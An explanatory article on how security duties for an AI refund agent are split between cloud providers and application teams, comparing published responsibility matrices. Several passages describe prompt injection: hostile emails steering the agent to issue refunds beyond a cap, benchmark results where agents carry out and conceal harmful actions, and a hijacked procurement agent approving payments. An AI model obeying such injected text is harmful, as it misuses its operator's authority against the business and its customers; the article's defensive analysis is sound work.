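# Dividing security controls for an AI agent between the cloud platform and the application team

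## What an agent on a managed cloud platform consists of, and who controls each part

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model decides what to do next and other software carries out those decisions. The model alone produces only text. An agent surrounds it with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. With these parts, a system that could otherwise only draft a reply to a shopper can also look up the shopper's order and send money.

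A company can run all of this on its own computers or rent most of it from a cloud company as a managed platform. On a managed platform, the customer supplies the instructions, code and choice of tools, while the cloud company (the platform provider) supplies the machines, keeps each customer's work separate and keeps the service running. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is one such platform. Its *Overview* covers separate services for hosting the agent, storing its memories, connecting it to tools, managing its logins, running code in a sandbox and recording what it did.

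The cloud provider and the application team each control parts of the same system, and either can leave it open to attack. Any division of the security work has to start with who can change each part.

### The refund agent

A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to reduce the time its staff spend on refunds. The agent reads emails from shoppers, looks up their orders, runs code on spreadsheets (for example, to calculate what share of a mixed delivery arrived broken) and issues refunds of up to 200 dollars through a payments service. The retailer hosts the agent on a managed platform like AgentCore and uses a model trained by a separate company. The retailer's application team wrote the agent's instructions and code. A separate internal platform team runs the cloud accounts and networks for this application and several others.

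The six agencies advise organisations to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This agent's task is borderline. A single wrong refund costs the retailer at most 200 dollars, but the agent can issue many, and the order system behind it holds names and addresses.

### One email, step by step

The retailer's backend program takes a shopper's email from the support mailbox and passes it to the agent, so the shopper never contacts the agent directly. The backend has to prove its identity with either AWS credentials or a token from a login service such as Okta. AgentCore checks that proof before it accepts the request, according to *microVMs*, a page of AWS's AgentCore manual. AWS runs this check, and the retailer decides which callers pass it.

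The backend sends the request to an endpoint, an address that points to one version of the agent. Every change to the agent's code or settings creates a new version, which nobody can alter, and the default endpoint automatically switches to the newest version. Anyone at the retailer with permission to update the agent can therefore release new behaviour to shoppers immediately, unless the team has made separate endpoints for testing and live use.

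AgentCore then opens a runtime session in its own microVM, a small virtual machine with its own processor, memory and file system. By default, AWS shuts the machine down after 15 minutes without activity, or after eight hours regardless of activity, and wipes its memory. AWS controls the microVM's isolation, while the retailer controls what runs inside it and writes the execution role, the cloud identity whose permissions the agent's code uses while it runs. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* states that AgentCore does not enforce any link between sessions and users, so the retailer also has to track which session belongs to which user.

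The harness runs inside the microVM. It is a loop of code that sends the model its instructions, the email and a list of tools, reads the reply, and carries out any tool call it contains. The application team can write this loop or use one that AWS manages. If AWS manages the loop, it maintains the code and checks that each request has the right structure. According to AWS's *Security and access controls*, it does not inspect what the prompts mean. It also passes extra model settings to the model's supplier unchanged.

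The model call may leave the platform, since AgentCore works with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others as well as Amazon's own. Only the company that trained the model can change its underlying behavior. The retailer chooses the model and can change it at any time. AWS's *AgentCore harness in now generally available* (2026) advertised that users of the managed harness could switch model suppliers mid-session.

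If the model outputs a request to look up an order, the harness makes that tool call, perhaps through a gateway, which is a service between callers, agents and tools that can check each request against rules. AWS operates AgentCore's gateway, but the retailer writes the rules, which specify the tools and actions allowed, under what conditions and with which arguments. The rules apply only to calls that pass through the gateway, so they don't cover a tool that the agent's code reaches by another route. The payments service belongs to another company, which sets its own limits on what it will accept.

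Anything the agent noted during the session disappears with the microVM unless the team has set up persistent storage. AgentCore has a separate memory service for facts that should last, and several agents can share one store. AWS runs the store, and the retailer decides what goes into it. That decision needs more care than it may seem to, because a sentence from a stranger's email that reaches long-term memory will remain there after AWS has erased the session.

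The last component is a set of logs. AWS CloudTrail records who called the agent, when, from which network address and with what result. Amazon CloudWatch records the commands that callers ran inside a session, and a request ID links the two. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, the company supplies the recording tools, and the customer is responsible for enabling them, setting alarms and reading the results.

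### Security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud

Cloud companies had a general rule for dividing security responsibilities with customers long before agents. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the hardware, software, networks and buildings that run its services. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning what it puts there and how it sets things up. The customer inherits some controls, such as the locks on the data centre, and must supply others alone. Both parties share responsibility for controls such as patching, AWS's standard example, where AWS fixes flaws in its infrastructure and customers patch their own operating systems and applications.

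AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies the rule to agents in almost the same words, and adds that the customer's responsibility depends on which service it uses. So the distinction between security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud does not establish much about who is responsible for what until the service is specified.

The usual names for the kinds of cloud service come from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards agency, which sorts them by what the customer controls. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents machines and controls the operating system and everything above it. With platform as a service, the customer controls its applications and perhaps some settings of the environment that hosts them. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished program and controls little beyond a few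 user settings. Whichever kind of service it uses, the customer remains responsible for its data, devices, accounts and identities, according to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*.

Managed agent platforms came later and sit between the last two kinds. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, gives them a category of their own, "Agent-PaaS", in CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). The retailer could in principle obtain a refund agent in any of four ways:

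| How the retailer obtains the agent | What the provider runs | What the retailer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Rented machines | Buildings, hardware, the layer that creates virtual machines | Operating system, harness, agent code, tools, permissions, data |
| Managed platform | All of that, plus the operating system | Harness, agent code, tools, permissions, data |
| Managed agent platform | All of that, plus session isolation and, if the retailer wants them, the harness, gateway and memory service | Choice of model, instructions, tools, gateway rules, permissions, data |
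| Finished software | The whole application | Data, accounts, identities, some settings |

The retailer writes less code with each step down the table, but its duties shrink more slowly. On the managed harness, it only has to declare a model, tools, instructions and skills (bundles of instructions and scripts), and AWS handles the computing environment around them. AWS still lists the customer as responsible for access permissions, network configuration, the trustworthiness of every skill, checking input and preventing prompt injection. The provider takes over much more at the bottom of the table. For products such as Copilot, Microsoft assumes operational responsibility for the full application stack, including plugins and safety systems.

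Who handles security patches can also vary within a single product. If the application team uploads its agent to AgentCore as plain code, AWS patches the programming language's runtime, at least until support for that version ends. If the team uploads a container image, which packages the code with the software it depends on, the team has to rebuild the image to get security fixes.

In August 2026, AWS began to offer agents on managed virtual machines in the customer's own account, as InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) reported. This option keeps the same programming interfaces but changes the security boundary. Several agents can share one machine, and AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* warns that nothing isolates them from each other, so code belonging to one agent can read the credentials of all. The customer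 can, however, inspect the machines and apply its own account-wide rules to them. A team that changes this one setting to get past the eight-hour limit also becomes responsible for isolating its agents from each other.

### The parties

AWS's documentation addresses the customer as "you", which is enough for a contract, but inside the retailer "you" covers at least two groups. The application team knows what the refund agent is for and which tools it needs. The internal platform team may never have read the agent's instructions, but it runs the accounts, the private networks and the company-wide rules. AWS's security advice includes a permission rule that forces every agent into approved private networks, which a central team would typically set once for the whole company. AWS also promotes AgentCore as a base for a company's own internal agent platform, with approved tools, shared memory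 and central monitoring, which would make the internal platform team a supplier to the application team too.

CoSAI treats internal infrastructure teams and cloud companies such as AWS as one role, the AI platform provider. This makes sense for developers, who build on services from both, but it hides a difference that matters when dividing duties. The retailer's managers can order their own platform team to take on a task, but they can hold AWS only to its terms and documentation. When AWS assigns a task to the customer, the retailer still has to decide whether its platform team or its application team will do it.

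The company that trained the model may be a fourth party. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) defines the model provider as a separate role, held by the organisation that develops, trains and distributes the models on which others build. Amazon is both platform provider and model provider if the retailer uses one of its Nova models, but with Claude or Gemini on AgentCore, the retailer also depends on a separate firm that cannot see the retailer's permissions or network. CoSAI holds the model provider accountable for how susceptible the base model is to prompt injection and for documenting known weaknesses.

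### What an agent changes

In an ordinary refund program, a programmer fixes the order of the steps, so a reviewer can tell from the code which systems the program will call. An agent chooses its steps while it runs, and the six agencies point out that it may act differently on prompts that look identical. A reviewer can still determine from the agent's tools and permissions which actions it could take, but can't tell from the code which of them it will take.

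The agent also acts for many people through one identity. The retailer's backend calls it on behalf of every shopper, and the agent uses the same execution role regardless of who wrote the email. When the backend logs in with AWS credentials, the managed harness does not pass the individual user's identity to the tools. An order system called this way can identify the refund agent as the caller, but it has no independent evidence of which shopper the call is for.

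The most awkward change is that the agent holds its permissions while it reads text from strangers. Prompt injection is text that causes an agent reading it to follow instructions its operator did not give. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the system and indirect when the attacker plants it somewhere the system will later read it, such as an email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why it is hard to eliminate. SQL injection, an older flaw in which a database treats a visitor's input as a command, can be reliably prevented because databases can keep commands and data apart. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so filters and special training can make an attack less likely but may never rule it out.

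Measurements support this, though they differ on the size of the problem. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. The criterion for success was strict, since the agent had to both carry out the harmful action and conceal it, but contestants had the advantage of seeing the whole conversation, which a stranger writing to a retailer cannot do. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of the same kind of attack, reports higher rates for agents without defences, with 19.6% of attacked runs compromised according to a model acting as judge and 15.4% according to a rule-based check. Those figures are averages across a range of models, some as old as Claude 3 Haiku, so a retailer with a current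 model might do better.

Even the lowest of these rates matters for an agent with a public email address. If each hostile email had an independent 0.5% chance of working, someone who sent 200 would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

David C recommends treating the model as a "confused deputy", a trusted component that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority, and limiting that authority. This applies least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. The six agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent without such limits, which has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow gains all of that access and approves payments, and the logs look normal because every action came from a trusted identity.

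A stricter form of the principle, which David C takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. The refund agent cannot meet that standard, because its job is to read shoppers' requests and grant refunds that shoppers cannot grant themselves. The remaining safeguards are to keep its other permissions small and to enforce limits where the model cannot override them. The 200-dollar cap is enforced that way if the gateway or the payments service applies it. If the cap appears only in the agent's instructions, a well-written email might be enough to get past it.

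## How published responsibility matrices divide the controls

A responsibility matrix is a table that names, for each control, who performs it and who is accountable for it. Cloud companies publish short ones, usually a list of their own tasks beside a list of the customer's. Two industry groups, CoSAI and the Cloud Security Alliance, have published longer matrices that also cover model makers and application developers. The retailer could use any of these to divide the work on its refund agent, but they assign some controls to different parties, even identity management.

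### Controls that a system inherits

The practice is older than AI agents. *2.4 security control designations*, part of an earlier edition of the control catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency, defines three types of control. Someone else builds and runs a "common" control, and the system inherits its protection. A "system-specific" control is the system owner's own work, and a "hybrid" control is partly inherited and partly the owner's work. On AgentCore, the locks on the data centre are a common control, reviewing the refund agent's code is system-specific, and checking callers, which AWS and the retailer split, is hybrid. Cloud companies now call hybrid controls "shared".

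In the 2020 edition of *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, NIST removed the words that said whether an "information system" or an "organization" had to satisfy each control, so that each control would describe only an outcome. According to the catalogue, organisations still have to choose suitable controls, implement them correctly and demonstrate that they work. It is up to them to agree with their suppliers who does each part of that work.

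### AWS's lists for AgentCore

AWS publishes one pair of lists for AgentCore Runtime, the service that hosts agents, and another for the managed harness that runs on top of it. The Runtime lists assign five items to AWS and seven to the customer, while the harness lists assign six to AWS and nine to the customer. A retailer that uses the harness to run its agent loop is therefore responsible for more listed items than one that writes its own loop.

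The managed harness adds the harness code to AWS's responsibilities and two checks to the customer's, one on the model settings and one on where skills come from. The customer needs to make these checks because each request can carry its own settings and skills, and AWS passes both on without inspecting them. A team that writes its own loop can leave those options out. Maintaining a loop is still far more work than checking two fields, but a team that has just handed the loop to AWS might not expect any new duties.

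| Item | Own loop, uploaded as code | Own loop, in a container image | Managed harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches to the operating system kernel | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Patches to the language runtime | AWS, until support ends | Customer | AWS, unless the customer supplies the image |
| Code of the loop | Customer | Customer | AWS |
| Refusing requests that name a tool to run | Customer | Customer | AWS |
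| Model settings and skills in a request | Customer, in its own code | Customer, in its own code | Customer |
| Preventing prompt injection | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The fourth row covers callers who try to bypass the model by specifying a tool call themselves. The managed harness rejects any request that ends in a ready-made tool call, but a team that runs its own agent loop must write that check itself.

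AWS also warns that an automatic security patch can break code that relied on the earlier, insecure behaviour. It recommends container images to customers who cannot accept that risk, and a team that uses them decides when to apply patches.

AWS divides responsibility by where software runs, even if AWS wrote the software. Each microVM contains a small AWS program, the platform server, which manages the session and its storage. AWS makes the customer responsible for everything inside the microVM, including the agent's interactions with that server. The application team must therefore stop its agent's tools from reaching the server, which the team did not write and may not know about. AWS limits the damage by isolating the server from other sessions and customers.

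### Microsoft's and Google's statements

Microsoft divides an AI application into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application around the model, and how people use it. Microsoft says that whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, although a provider may offer some controls as settings. This rule is easy to apply to finished software, where Microsoft performs nearly every task below the usage layer.

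Microsoft's division of responsibility is harder to apply to a managed platform. Its *Artificial Intelligence overview* lists model design, tuning and integration on such a platform as shared between Microsoft and the customer, but it also lists model selection, prompt engineering, fine-tuning and integration as the customer's responsibility. A customer can't tell from this which part of the tuning Microsoft is responsible for.

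Neither page has a separate layer for agents, so the details here come from the documentation for Foundry Agent Service, Microsoft's counterpart to AgentCore. Its hosted agents, a preview feature, run the customer's own code. Managing their identities has at least three parts. Microsoft creates an identity for each agent when the customer deploys it. One of Microsoft's deployment tools also gives that identity a default role, if the customer uses it. The customer grants any further access, for example to its own storage.

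Microsoft accepts much less responsibility for outside components. Customers bear the risk when they connect third-party servers, agents and code, or use models outside the group Microsoft calls Azure Direct. They must supply their own safeguards for these, such as content filters. If the retailer moved its refund agent to Foundry, the payments service would fall under this rule, and the model might too. Microsoft also lists making financial transactions among the uses customers should consider carefully.

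The division of controls can change even if a team keeps using the same product. In June, Microsoft (2026) added built-in guardrails to hosted agents, which block harmful input before it reaches the agent's code and filter unsafe output. Teams previously had to connect a content filter themselves, so any matrix they wrote before the change became out of date on that row. The guardrails may not help the retailer much, because Microsoft's examples of harmful input are violent instructions and inappropriate prompts, and a malicious email to a refund agent could be polite.

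Google Cloud publishes a similar pair of lists for its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The clearest item is patching, where Google builds new versions of its container and machine images in response to new vulnerabilities, and the customer has to make sure its services use the latest version. Monitoring appears on both lists. Google watches the platform, and customers watch their own applications and report incidents to Google. Neither list has an entry for prompts, tools or an agent's memory, so the same lists could apply to a service that only trained and hosted models.

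### Who does the work and who answers for it

CoSAI's May 2026 framework covers more parties than any provider's lists. It divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Its eight roles, or "personas", range from the companies that train models to the people who use the finished system. It also distinguishes four operating models: finished software, a general AI platform, an agent platform, and rented machines. Its central rule is "exactly one accountable party per activity".

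CoSAI bases its tables on RACI, a project-management notation whose letters stand for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. The responsible party does the work. The accountable party must make sure the work is done and deal with the consequences if it is not. CoSAI mostly replaces "consulted" and "informed" with "support" and "not involved".

In its row for identity and access management, for example, the cloud provider is responsible, the customer organisation is accountable, the application developer and the agentic provider (the supplier of the agent platform) give support, and the model provider is not involved. For the refund agent, this would mean AWS manages identity and the retailer answers for how well AWS does it.

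That is half right, because AWS runs the system that checks logins and permissions, but the retailer writes the execution role, and AWS's own lists assign access controls and resource policies to the customer. In its description of the platform provider, CoSAI itself expects the provider to supply the building blocks that customers use to make their own access policies. The row combines running the permission system with deciding what it should permit. A retailer that copied the row would record AWS as the party that decides what the refund agent may do.

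Keeping the two words apart is still useful, because a customer can hand over work and still bear the consequences. Customers carry the risk of their data being compromised even when a cloud company holds it, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2025). Companies also answer for what their software tells the public. In a case that CoSAI cites, a Canadian ruling required Air Canada to pay a customer 812.02 dollars after its chatbot contradicted the airline's bereavement policy.

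### Whether CoSAI's tables follow its rule

CoSAI summarises the framework in a table with one cell for the customer and one for the provider at each combination of layer and operating model. These are the customer's cells:

| Layer | Finished software | AI platform | Agent platform | Rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Shared | Customer-owned | Customer-owned | Customer-owned |
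| Information | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Application | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Platform | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Model provider | Not applicable | Model evaluation | Shared | Customer-owned |

All 20 of the provider's cells read "Provider-managed".

The 11 "Shared" cells may still follow the rule, because a layer contains many activities and each could have one accountable party even if the layer has two. But a "Shared" cell does not identify those activities, so a control assigned to both parties can easily end up with neither taking responsibility for it.

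The seven "Customer-owned" cells are harder to defend because the same layers are also labeled "Provider-managed". CoSAI defines "Customer-owned" to mean that the customer has full accountability and the provider offers no default controls. It defines "Provider-managed" to mean that the provider owns and operates the layer and the customer inherits its controls. A layer cannot fit both definitions. CoSAI may have meant "Provider-managed" to cover only the provider's portion of each layer, but then the label would apply to every layer, and the provider's half of the table would not distinguish between them.

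CoSAI's appendix is better because it has entries that the retailer could use almost unchanged. For rented machines, it makes the customer responsible for the operating system, model serving, guardrails and monitoring at the platform layer, and the provider responsible for computing, storage and networking. For agent platforms, the customer selects and configures tools while the provider supplies the catalogue and connectors.

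The appendix also has four RACI tables, with 17 rows in total, that assign individual controls. Every row has exactly one accountable party, which appears to correct the summary, but the assignments conflict with other parts of the framework. The conflicts are worst for the company that supplies the agent platform.

CoSAI gives this agentic provider a role in 12 of the 17 rows, and in all 12 that role is only to support. Yet CoSAI's list of roles gives the same provider primary responsibility for safety controls around tool execution. A separate table on prompts makes the provider accountable for planning and tool-calling prompts on managed platforms. AWS does not accept that role for its managed harness, where customers are responsible for preventing prompt injection. The prompt table also marks accountability for documents that the agent retrieves as "Shared", which would probably apply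 whenever the refund agent looked up an order.

CoSAI breaks its rule in a summary of the evidence each party should keep, which lists two accountable parties for three of the five layers. For example, the application developer and the agentic provider are both accountable for the application layer.

The tables also create a problem within the customer's own company. The main control tables combine the eight roles into five columns, and one, "End User/Organization", covers everyone from a support worker to the board. In the four rows on applications, the end-user organisation does the work and the application developer is accountable for it. The refund agent's developers are the retailer's own employees, so a small team would be accountable for the work of the company that employs it.

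CoSAI's worked example suggests how the rule is meant to work. A prompt injection attack gets past a customer-service chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data. CoSAI divides accountability among four parties. The platform provider is accountable for isolating customers from each other, the application developer for checking input and limiting the chatbot's access to data, the deploying organisation for classifying the data and planning its response to incidents, and the model provider for the model's underlying weakness. The rule works here because CoSAI has split the problem into pieces small enough for one owner each, but it fails in the summary table because each piece there is a whole layer.

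### Autonomy levels

CoSAI also makes accountability depend on how independently the agent acts. It uses six levels, adapted from a standard for self-driving vehicles:

- **L0:** the software only gives information, and a person does everything else.
- **L1:** a person starts each action.
- **L2:** a person approves a plan before the agent carries it out.
- **L3:** the agent acts within guardrails while a person watches.
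- **L4:** the agent acts alone within one area, and a person handles exceptions.
- **L5:** the agent makes decisions across several areas, and people review them afterwards.

At L0 and L1, the user or the organisation is mainly accountable for what the agent does. At L2 and L3, accountability moves to the application developer, who must build the approval steps or guardrails. At L4 and L5, CoSAI says the agentic provider "assumes shared accountability with the application developer" for the agent's behaviour, while the organisation remains accountable for setting its limits.

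The reasoning behind this is sensible, because a person who approves every refund can catch a bad one. If nobody reviews refunds, only the people who built the system can prevent the mistake. But sharing accountability at the top two levels contradicts CoSAI's own rule, and those levels cover the agents that people watch least.

The refund agent is at L4 if it pays refunds on its own and passes only unusual cases to staff. Under CoSAI's framework, AWS would then share accountability for the agent's behaviour. AWS's own lists do not mention autonomy levels, and they always make the customer responsible for the security of agent code. CoSAI leaves liability and enforcement to laws and contracts. It advises organisations to write responsibilities into their vendor contracts and, at L5, to demand clauses on the results of the agent's decisions. A retailer that rents a standard service may have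 little power to obtain such terms.

Microsoft's terms take the opposite approach for Foundry's Browser Automation Tool, a highly autonomous tool that carries out tasks on websites without a person intervening. Microsoft says that customers who use the tool acknowledge that they bear "responsibility and liability" for any use of it and of the agents built with it. The provider took on less responsibility because the agent could do more, which seems commercially natural. Customers therefore can't assume that a provider has accepted the role CoSAI gives it.

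AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts AI systems into five scopes, based on how much of the model and its data the customer owns. Its *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four, based on their freedom to act and on human oversight. According to Huang (2025) in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a Scope 1 agent can only read, a Scope 2 agent needs approval for every action, a Scope 3 agent acts alone once a person has started it, and a Scope 4 agent has full agency. The refund agent starts when an email arrives, so it belongs in Scope 3 if a shopper counts as the person who starts it, and in Scope 4 if only staff count.

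These schemes help a team decide how much protection an agent needs, but they do not replace a division of duties. AWS (2026) presents them as ways to define a system's scope and autonomy. CoSAI noted in May 2026 that AWS had published no shared responsibility model for AI. That is a fair description of AWS's general guidance, but the AgentCore lists do divide the work for one product.

Autonomy is also only a rough guide to how dangerous an agent is. CoSAI's example of an L4 system produces scheduled reports, but the refund agent is at the same level and can give away money.

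### The Agent Owner

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is the largest published division of controls. Version 1.1 divides 247 control objectives among five roles: the cloud provider, the model provider, the "orchestrated service provider" (roughly, a company that connects models to other services), the application provider and the AI customer. The Alliance designed the matrix for AI services in general, and published an extension for agents in June 2026 because agents can delegate to other agents, keep memories and use tools that belong to other organisations.

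The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) maps the five roles onto the ten layers of a reference design for agents. It also introduces an Agent Owner, who bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions". When an agent passes work to a sub-agent, Agent 3SRM traces accountability along the chain of delegation.

The retailer would be the natural owner of the refund agent. If the agent asked a second agent to judge photographs of broken goods, and the second agent approved a picture of an intact vase, the retailer would still be responsible for the refund. This is simpler than CoSAI's arrangement at L4 because one party is always ultimately responsible, and it is consistent with the Australian advice on risk.

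An Agent Owner does not replace the rest of a matrix, though. Naming one lets a shopper or regulator know who must put things right, but not who should have set the permission that let the mistake happen. The retailer also has to decide who acts as owner on its behalf, because a company can be accountable for a refund, but someone has to respond when the agent starts paying out at three in the morning.

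### The same controls side by side

The table below compares the documents on seven controls that the refund agent needs. The AWS column covers only AWS's two pairs of lists, and the Microsoft column combines Microsoft's general statements with its documentation for hosted agents.

| Control | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Customer | Microsoft creates the agent's identity; customer manages access | Each side for its own part | Platform provider does the work; organisation answers for it |
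| Credentials | No entry | Customer keeps secrets out of images and settings | No entry | No row |
| Network access | AWS runs the network; customer configures access | Private networking available | Google secures the network | No row for settings |
| Tool-call approval | No entry | Customer configures plugins | No entry | Organisation does the work; application developer answers for it |
| Encryption | No entry | No entry | Google offers customer-managed keys | Platform provider supplies it |
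| Availability | AWS | Microsoft handles scaling and saved sessions | No entry | Platform provider |
| Logging and monitoring | No entry | Microsoft supplies the tools | Each side for its own part | Organisation monitors tool use |

AWS's lists omit four of the seven controls, namely credentials, tool-call approval, encryption and logging. AWS gives advice on all four elsewhere in the same documentation, and it encrypts stored data by default. But a retailer that built its matrix from the lists alone would leave out all four.

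Tool-call approval is the most serious omission, because it is the control that can stop a refund after the model has been fooled. Microsoft and CoSAI come closest to covering it, with entries for plugins. Neither entry specifies who sets the 200-dollar cap, who enforces it, or who checks that it still works after the team releases a new version of the agent.

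## How a shared control comes to be unowned or owned twice

The refund agent's 200-dollar cap requires at least five separate pieces of work before it protects the retailer's money, and different people can be responsible for each one.

| Duty | What it means for the cap | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the default | Decide what the gateway does with a refund request when nobody has written a rule | AWS |
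| Configure | Write the rule that refuses refunds above 200 dollars | Application team |
| Operate | Apply the rule to every call | AWS |
| Check | Try a 201-dollar refund after each release and confirm that the gateway refuses it | Application team or internal platform team |
| Respond | Stop the agent and recover the money if a larger refund goes through | Application team, internal platform team or payments company |

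AWS and the application team can truthfully say that they operate and configured the cap, respectively, even if nobody has tested whether it blocks a 201-dollar refund. Checking is probably the easiest duty to overlook, because people complain within minutes when a gateway stops working, but nobody complains about a missing test until a bad refund goes out.

### Five ways a division can fail

An unowned duty is one that nobody performs because each side believes the other does. The analysts Dave Vellante and Krista Case write in SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) that early cloud customers often assumed AWS or another vendor would safeguard their data simply because it was in the cloud.

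A duty is owned twice when both sides believe it is theirs. They may interfere with each other, for example if the internal platform team sets a company-wide cap of 100 dollars and the application team's next release changes it back to 200. Each side may also do less because it relies on the other. This reduced effort is harder to notice than a conflict, because a matrix with two names in a cell looks well covered.

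An unsafe default goes unfixed when the provider expects customers to tighten it but they assume it is already safe. AgentCore's default endpoint, which automatically switches to an agent's newest version, would be an example if the application team assumed that AWS held new versions back for testing.

Sometimes a matrix assigns a duty to a party that lacks the means to perform it. Suppose the retailer makes its application team responsible for limiting the agent's egress (the traffic leaving its environment), but only the internal platform team can change the network. The application team can do little except ask the platform team for changes. CoSAI's rule of one accountable party per activity would not reveal this problem, because the matrix lists exactly one owner for the duty.

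Finally, a correct division can become wrong when the service changes. If the retailer moved its agent to AgentCore's shared virtual machines, it would take over isolating agents from each other. Microsoft's new guardrails, by contrast, moved work from customers to Microsoft. The retailer will keep using the old matrix unless someone there has the job of following such changes.

### When a second owner helps

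Giving a duty to two parties on purpose can be sensible, and some simple arithmetic shows when. The percentages here are illustrative, not measurements.

Suppose one diligent person checks the refund agent's permissions and misses 10% of faults. If a second person checks just as carefully and independently, both miss a fault only 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and each now misses 40%, then 40% × 40% = 16% of faults escape, which is more than the one diligent checker missed, even though the retailer now pays for two.

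A pair of checkers does worse than one careful person with a 10% miss rate only if each checker misses more than about 32%, because the pair's miss rate is the square of the individual rate. Each checker's miss rate can therefore roughly triple before the pair does worse, so the arithmetic doesn't show that double ownership is usually harmful.

It also matters whether both people relax. If one still misses 10% and the other misses 40%, the pair misses only 4%. A careless second checker can't make the result worse as long as the first stays diligent and the two don't interfere with each other. This is a good argument for naming one accountable owner and treating anyone else as a backup.

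The assumption that the checkers fail independently is less likely to hold. Both might read the same log, which might leave out one of the agent's tools. If a common cause like this defeats both checkers in 5% of cases, and each independently misses 10% of the rest, the pair misses 5% + (95% × 1%), or about 6%.

| Who checks | Each one's miss rate | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|
| One diligent owner | 10% | 10% |
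| Two diligent, independent owners | 10% | 1% |
| One diligent owner and one relaxed owner | 10% and 40% | 4% |
| Two owners at the break-even point | About 32% | 10% |
| Two relaxed owners | 40% | 16% |
| Two diligent owners with a 5% common cause | 10% of the remaining cases | About 6% |

With the common cause present, a single owner would miss 14.5% and two would miss about 6%, so the second is still worth having. A third diligent owner would lower the rate only to 5.1%. Once there are two owners, the retailer would gain more from fixing the log than from adding another owner.

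### Research on redundancy

The political scientist Scott Sagan raised similar concerns about nuclear security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to add guards at nuclear facilities, but Sagan warned that extra guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce.

Sagan identified three mechanisms. In common-mode error, one cause defeats several safeguards at once. In social shirking, a form of diffusion of responsibility, people do less because they expect others to act. In overcompensation, people take more risks because they feel protected. For example, an application team might give its agent broader permissions because it trusts the gateway to stop bad calls. The arithmetic above leaves out overcompensation because it increases the number of faults rather than the share that checkers miss.

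Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested the three ideas by simulating a simple security system as it gained more guards. The results supported two of them, including common-mode error. These results depend on assumptions about how guards behave, and a simulation can't show how often real guards behave that way.

Sagan's argument applies only partly to cloud services. Common-mode error applies best because it depends on shared equipment, and a provider and its customer often rely on the same logs and login system. Social shirking is more plausible between the retailer's own two teams, who can see each other's work, than between the retailer and AWS. AWS runs the same service for many customers, so it is unlikely to relax because one retailer is careful. The retailer might neglect a duty because it trusts AWS, but it might also never have heard of the duty, which would require a different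 remedy.

### The Snowflake breaches of 2024

Snowflake runs a cloud service in which companies store and analyse data. From at least April 14, 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to log in to its customers' accounts, took their data and tried to extort many of them. Snowflake and the security firm Mandiant notified roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected, according to TechTarget's *Mandiant* (2024).

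The affected accounts did not require multi-factor authentication (MFA), which adds a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Credentials for at least 79.7% of the accounts the criminals used had already been exposed. Malware on computers outside Snowflake had stolen most of the passwords, some as early as 2020, and many customers had not changed theirs for up to four years.

SecurityWeek reported that Mandiant found no evidence that the criminals got in by breaching Snowflake's own corporate systems, and that it traced every case it handled to customers' credentials. Snowflake had brought in both Mandiant and CrowdStrike to respond to the incident, so neither firm was disinterested, although Snowflake (2024) did publish CrowdStrike's final report.

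Customers are usually responsible for passwords and login settings, and Snowflake mostly blamed its customers. But Snowflake had left MFA off by default, and its customers' administrators could not require it for a given role, according to CIO Dive. Each user had to choose to enrol. In iTWire's *Snowflake admins can now make MFA mandatory, thank goodness* (2024), David M Williams, a chief information officer who had been a Snowflake administrator, described repeatedly asking colleagues to enrol. Williams had "no power to turn it on for anyone but myself", though an administrator could turn MFA off for a user who lost a device.

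Snowflake's default was unsafe, and customers who were responsible for their users' logins had no setting that made those logins safe. Only Snowflake could have required MFA for everyone, and it had not done so. Customers could still have protected themselves by changing old passwords or using network allow lists, which accept logins only from trusted locations. The affected accounts had no such lists.

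In July 2024, Snowflake let administrators require MFA for every user in an account for the first time. It also provided a free scanner, on by default, that checked who was not using MFA. Snowflake began prompting those users to enrol, and repeated the prompt after three days if they dismissed it.

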